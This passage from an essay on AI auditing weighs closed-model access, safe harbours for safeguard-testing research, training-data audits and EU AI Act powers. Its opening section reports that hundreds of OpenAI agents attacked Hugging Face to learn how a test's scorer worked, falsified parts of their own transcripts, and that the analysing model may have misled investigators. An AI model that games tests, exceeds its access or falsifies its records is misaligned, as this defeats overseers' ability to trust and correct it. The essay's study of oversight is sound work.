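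The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. The investigators could request data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred.

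METR secured the right to describe the main terms and to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. It reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the text noted. This is a useful safeguard because readers at least know when to be suspicious.

Even so, METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Previously, people had believed that only one or two were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The Decoder reported that OpenAI had first said the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, which is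 worrying for anyone who audits AI systems from their logs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR's assessment informed the company's own analysis.

The investigators got better data partly because METR pointed out gaps in what OpenAI first gave them. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI could have refused to provide more, but it invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had.

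METR wrote that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that model, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

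### Testing without an invitation

Outsiders can also test a closed model through an ordinary account, but most large developers' terms of service forbid many important tests, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. Developers might also sue researchers under US laws on computer access and copyright.

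Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. It has two parts:

- **Legal:** the developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith. They must avoid harming users, report what they find promptly, and usually keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. The developer must not be the only judge of good faith.
- **Technical:** the developer promises not to suspend their accounts. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the developer could offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts that it suspended unfairly.

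The legal part handles the question of who decides well, because its protection depends on how people behave rather than who they are. The technical part is weaker if the developer chooses which universities and non-profits do the vetting. Neither part gives researchers deeper access or lets them test unreleased models, and a company's promise can't protect them from criminal charges.

Few developers have gone far towards this. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope unclear. Anthropic and Meta protected only conventional security research and kept the right to decide what counted as good faith. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive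 protection.

HackerOne (2026), which runs reward schemes for people who find software flaws, has since launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else does. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes.

### Proposed repairs

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including their security, their decision-making and the models they use only internally. They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors must rely on the company's word. The first is the best of current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth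 is feasible yet.

Brundage and colleagues propose rules on independence similar to those of Raji and colleagues. Auditors would disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would keep developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues haven't settled who should pay, but they call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could expect more work if developers adopted the plan.

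Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, address the security concerns that lead developers to refuse access. After workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists, they rated six kinds of access against seven risks, such as theft of the model or of an evaluator's login details. They matched each risk with precautions and said whether the developer or the evaluator should take them. The project, which Google supported, did not cover open models or government testers. Its recommendations could help developers who are willing to grant access, but they give evaluators no way to compel it.

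A law could decide which outsiders may examine a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Permanent evaluators could follow a model through its development instead of seeing it for a week before release. But they would be independent only if someone other than the laboratory appointed and paid them and let them publish.

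For now, the US is relying on companies' promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). In July, the Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts gave no company more than a C+ for risk assessment, and the institute found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

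The new commitment may not change that. The companies will hire their own auditors, an arrangement that Raji and colleagues' evidence counts against. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the people who might check them.

### What a download changes

Someone who downloads a model avoids most of these problems. They don't have to apply, explain their purpose or show the developer a draft. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers liked testing Meta's Llama models partly because nobody could close their accounts for doing so. Other people can also check the auditor's work by repeating the tests on the same file. By contrast, outsiders can't rerun METR's analysis from the thirty passages that OpenAI allowed it to quote.

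Open weights don't give outsiders complete freedom to test a model. Under Llama 2's licence, users lost their rights to the model if they used its outputs in intellectual-property litigation. Meta couldn't delete their copies, but an author who tested the model for a copyright case risked losing the right to use it.

The second premise is therefore largely right about current practice, since most outsiders who study closed models in any depth do so because a developer has agreed to it. But the premise doesn't hold in general, because a law could require developers to give independent auditors access without publishing anything.

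Downloads also don't help with models that developers keep to themselves. The main model in the Hugging Face incident, for example, was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Even if OpenAI had published the prototype's weights, they would not have contained the messages and transcripts that METR needed to work out what the agents had done.

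## What published weights leave out, and who must answer

An auditor may want to know what a model learned from, how a company has built it into a product, or how some other model behaves. Downloading the weights helps little with these questions, which weakens the third premise of the case for open weights, that the weights show what has to be audited.

### Training data

Researchers found some of the worst problems in AI by examining datasets rather than models. In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe studied LAION-400M, a public list of links to about 400 million captioned images that the German non-profit LAION gathered from the web. They found pornography, depictions of rape and racist stereotypes, some of which came up in searches for innocuous words. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared LAION-400M's captions with those of a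 later LAION collection of about two billion images and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion images, for child sexual abuse material. Possessing such images is a crime, so Thiel worked from the links. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) describes how Thiel used LAION's published safety scores to pick out suspicious entries. Specialist services then compared the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

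Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator, was trained on part of LAION-5B. An auditor with only its weights could not have found the links to abusive images that Thiel found in the dataset. Even an abusive output would not have proved that the training data contained abusive images, because a model can combine what it learned from legal pornography with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children. Thiel's audit was possible because LAION had published its data, and developers that keep their data private avoid this kind of check. But publication also let anyone use the links to look for the images, which is a good reason to let vetted auditors search some datasets without releasing them.

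People disagree about whether a developer can withhold training data and still call a model open source. The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and information about the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must say where others can get any public or purchasable data, but they only have to describe the rest. The Initiative argues that the law often forbids sharing data such as medical records, so a stricter rule would exclude models trained on them.

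Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free software projects, objected that this erodes the meaning of "open source", since nobody can fully study or reproduce a system without its data. Meta, whose Llama models did not meet the definition, objected instead that there was no single definition of open source AI and that older ones didn't fit the complexity of current models.

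A description of the training data can be enough for an audit if the auditor can get the data elsewhere. A description naming LAION-5B would have been enough for Thiel, who could then have examined the dataset itself. When the data are private, the auditor has to trust the developer's account of them. Kuhn's objection is therefore strong for private data, although auditors could also inspect such data under structured access.

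*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) identifies which conclusions researchers can safely draw from closed and open-weight models.

| What the researcher wants to do | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show that a behaviour is possible | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Measure a model's behaviour or compare models | Sufficient only in principle | Sufficient |
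| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | Not sufficient | Sometimes sufficient, but may also need data or training code |

Michaelov and colleagues use "closed model" to mean a chat service that returns only text, so their verdict doesn't apply to forms of structured access that provide more. They also have reservations about open weights. Researchers may need the training data and checkpoints from different stages of training to learn how the data shaped a model's behaviour. They may also need the data to interpret an ordinary test, because a model can score well if it has already seen the questions.

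### How much open developers disclose

Critics use "openwashing" to mean calling a model open while withholding much of what people would need to study it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, rated more than 45 systems as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 features, including training data, code, documentation and licences. They found that many supposedly open-source models were open-weight at best. BLOOMZ, a version of the collaboratively built BLOOM, did well, while Meta's Llama models were near the bottom. Such ratings are more useful to an auditor than a single label because they show which questions the auditor could investigate.

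Little has improved since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortfall. But fuller disclosure is possible. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code.

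The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose rather than on whether they publish weights. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they had built their main model, what it could do and how people used it. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, although the questions had changed.

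| Developers | Weights of main model | Average score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM, AI21 Labs | Published | 81 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | Published | 30 |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer, xAI | Not published | About 35 |

The five open developers averaged about 50, well above the closed ones, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The three best-known open developers did slightly worse than the average closed one. Writer, which kept its weights private, scored 72 and came second overall.

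IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks. That demand explains the top of the ranking better than openness does. The scores also partly reflect companies' effort, since those that prepared their own reports did better than the six whose information the researchers gathered.

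Companies were especially secretive about their data. Eight of the 13, including AI21 Labs, scored zero on all five questions about the data's size, its make-up and whether outsiders could get it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so the problem that Michaelov and colleagues describe affects even the most transparent companies.

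### The product people use

People rarely use a model on its own. A commercial chatbot may include hidden instructions from the company, filters that block some answers, web search and a memory of past conversations. Michaelov and colleagues point out that researchers who test such a product can't tell which part caused a result. With open weights, they can test the model alone.

That helps a scientist who wants to understand the model, but an auditor who wants to know how a company treats its customers needs to examine the whole product. If a bank builds a loan adviser on an open model, the auditor can download the model but not the bank's instructions, its filters or the customer records the adviser uses. The model might treat men and women alike in the auditor's tests even though the finished product does not.

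For questions about effects on people, Michaelov and colleagues recommend studying the systems people use, even closed ones. One discriminatory answer proves that a product can give one, but it is much harder to establish how often this happens, because companies keep changing their products. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, and OpenAI later withdrew both versions of GPT-3.5. Downloaded weights don't change, but the company's customers may no longer be using them.

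Publishing weights can reduce how much anyone knows about how a model is used. The developer of a hosted model has records of its use and could give auditors a sample, but nobody has a complete record for a model that thousands of people run on their own machines. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which publish weights, scored zero on the transparency index's questions about usage. Among the closed developers, Writer got full marks on these questions and Anthropic got 60%, while the other six scored 20% or less.

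### Models that nobody can download

An audit of one model is only indirect evidence about another, and the strongest models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the open ones trail them. For each open-weight model, Raschka took its score on a combined index of tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

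With gaps this small, auditors worried about a dangerous ability in a closed model can probably examine a comparable ability in an open one within a few months. But Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score in private long before they release anything. Two models with equal scores may also have quite different faults, because their developers trained them on different data and corrected them in different ways. For example, a probe that detects lying in Kimi might fail on Claude.

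Auditing open models is also useful in itself, because these models have many users. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, so this count leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

The third premise therefore holds for questions about what a particular published model can do, but it fails for most questions about the model's origins, its use in products and its closed competitors.

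### Who has to respond

The fourth premise is that someone will have to answer for what an audit finds. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (for business)*, gave the best-known argument against expecting this from openness alone. They argued that companies that release a model still control most of the scarce resources in AI, including the computing power, data and labour needed to build and run large systems. Outsiders who improve the model or build on it may strengthen the company that released it, for instance by getting used to its software tools. Companies can also use the language of openness to argue for lighter regulation. People can study an open model without gaining any influence over what its developer does next.

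West helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and Whittaker co-founded it. In *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), the institute also warned that relying on audits puts the burden of finding harm on the people with the fewest resources and draws attention away from rules on what companies may build.

The best reply is that regulators, courts and journalists need evidence before they can act, and anyone can use public evidence. In 2018, for example, Buolamwini and Gebru published the error rates of face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, which misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reported that all three companies released new versions within seven months, cutting the error rate for darker-skinned women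 by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misjudged the sex of 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

This is good evidence that public findings can change products even when no law requires companies to act. It does little to support publishing weights, because the auditors had only black-box access to closed products. Their influence came from being able to publish the results and name the companies. The companies could still have ignored the results, and might have done so if the findings had been less embarrassing.

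Courts can go further than auditors because they can order a company to disclose its records. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. The lawsuit concerned pirated books that the company had downloaded, though Anthropic has never published its models' weights. But Wan and colleagues also think that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to keep quiet about their training data.

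### When a published model has a fault

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) claim that open-weight models face external accountability in a way that closed ones don't, because outsiders can check the developer's claims, more people can test the model, and testers can use the same tools as an attacker. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights.

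These advantages help with scrutiny, but none of them obliges anyone to respond. Tse and colleagues later acknowledge that the benefits depend on whether people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find, and that responsibility remains unsettled when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

A developer that does want to fix a fault may not be able to fix it for every user. If auditors find a fault in a hosted model, the developer can correct it for everyone by updating its own copy. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and ask people to switch, without knowing who has the old one. Other developers may have built products on the old version or published altered copies, and the fault remains in those products and copies until each developer chooses to replace the faulty version. Tse and colleagues add that people who publish altered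 copies don't reliably pass on the original restrictions on use.

For example, Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, removed its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but this did not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

Published weights cannot be recalled, which also makes it harder to decide when to publish an audit. Researchers who find a security flaw in a hosted model can keep it confidential until the developer has fixed it. Some copies of an open model may never get the fix, so publishing the details helps both people who want to repair their own copies and people who want to exploit others' copies. On the other hand, outsiders can test whether a new version of an open model fixes the flaw, whereas the developer of a closed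 model may have fixed only the examples in the auditors' report.

Licences don't guarantee control over how published weights are used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited this.

Tse and colleagues therefore recommend more checking before release, with auditors getting full access and retraining the model as an attacker might. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer can thus offer structured access first and open weights later, which gives auditors a chance to find faults while the developer can still fix every copy.

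### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's template, the summary lists the main datasets and websites, so it could reveal that a developer had used LAION-5B, but it wouldn't identify individual images.

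Most developers must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Open-source developers are exempt from all these duties if they publish the weights, with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They don't have to publish the training data to qualify. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that such an exemption could encourage openwashing, since a developer can avoid duties by choosing the right licence while withholding what auditors most need.

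The exemption no longer applies once a model poses a systemic risk, meaning that its abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others. Whether or not the weights are published, the developer must then test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who significantly changes a released model's generality, abilities or systemic risk becomes its provider under the law, with a provider's duties.

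The Commission can demand information from the developer of any general-purpose model. If the answers don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act.

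These powers are an exception to the second premise, that only publication gives outsiders a model's internals without the developer's consent. The Commission can also order a developer to correct the problems its experts find, which people who download a model can't do. But only the Commission and its appointees can use these powers. Companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain about its developer, while a journalist or a tenants' group can't demand access and can only hope the Commission takes an interest. Open weights at least let such groups gather evidence to bring to the Commission.

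The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer can comply by switching off a closed model. If the weights are open, it can stop distributing them but cannot delete the copies other people hold.
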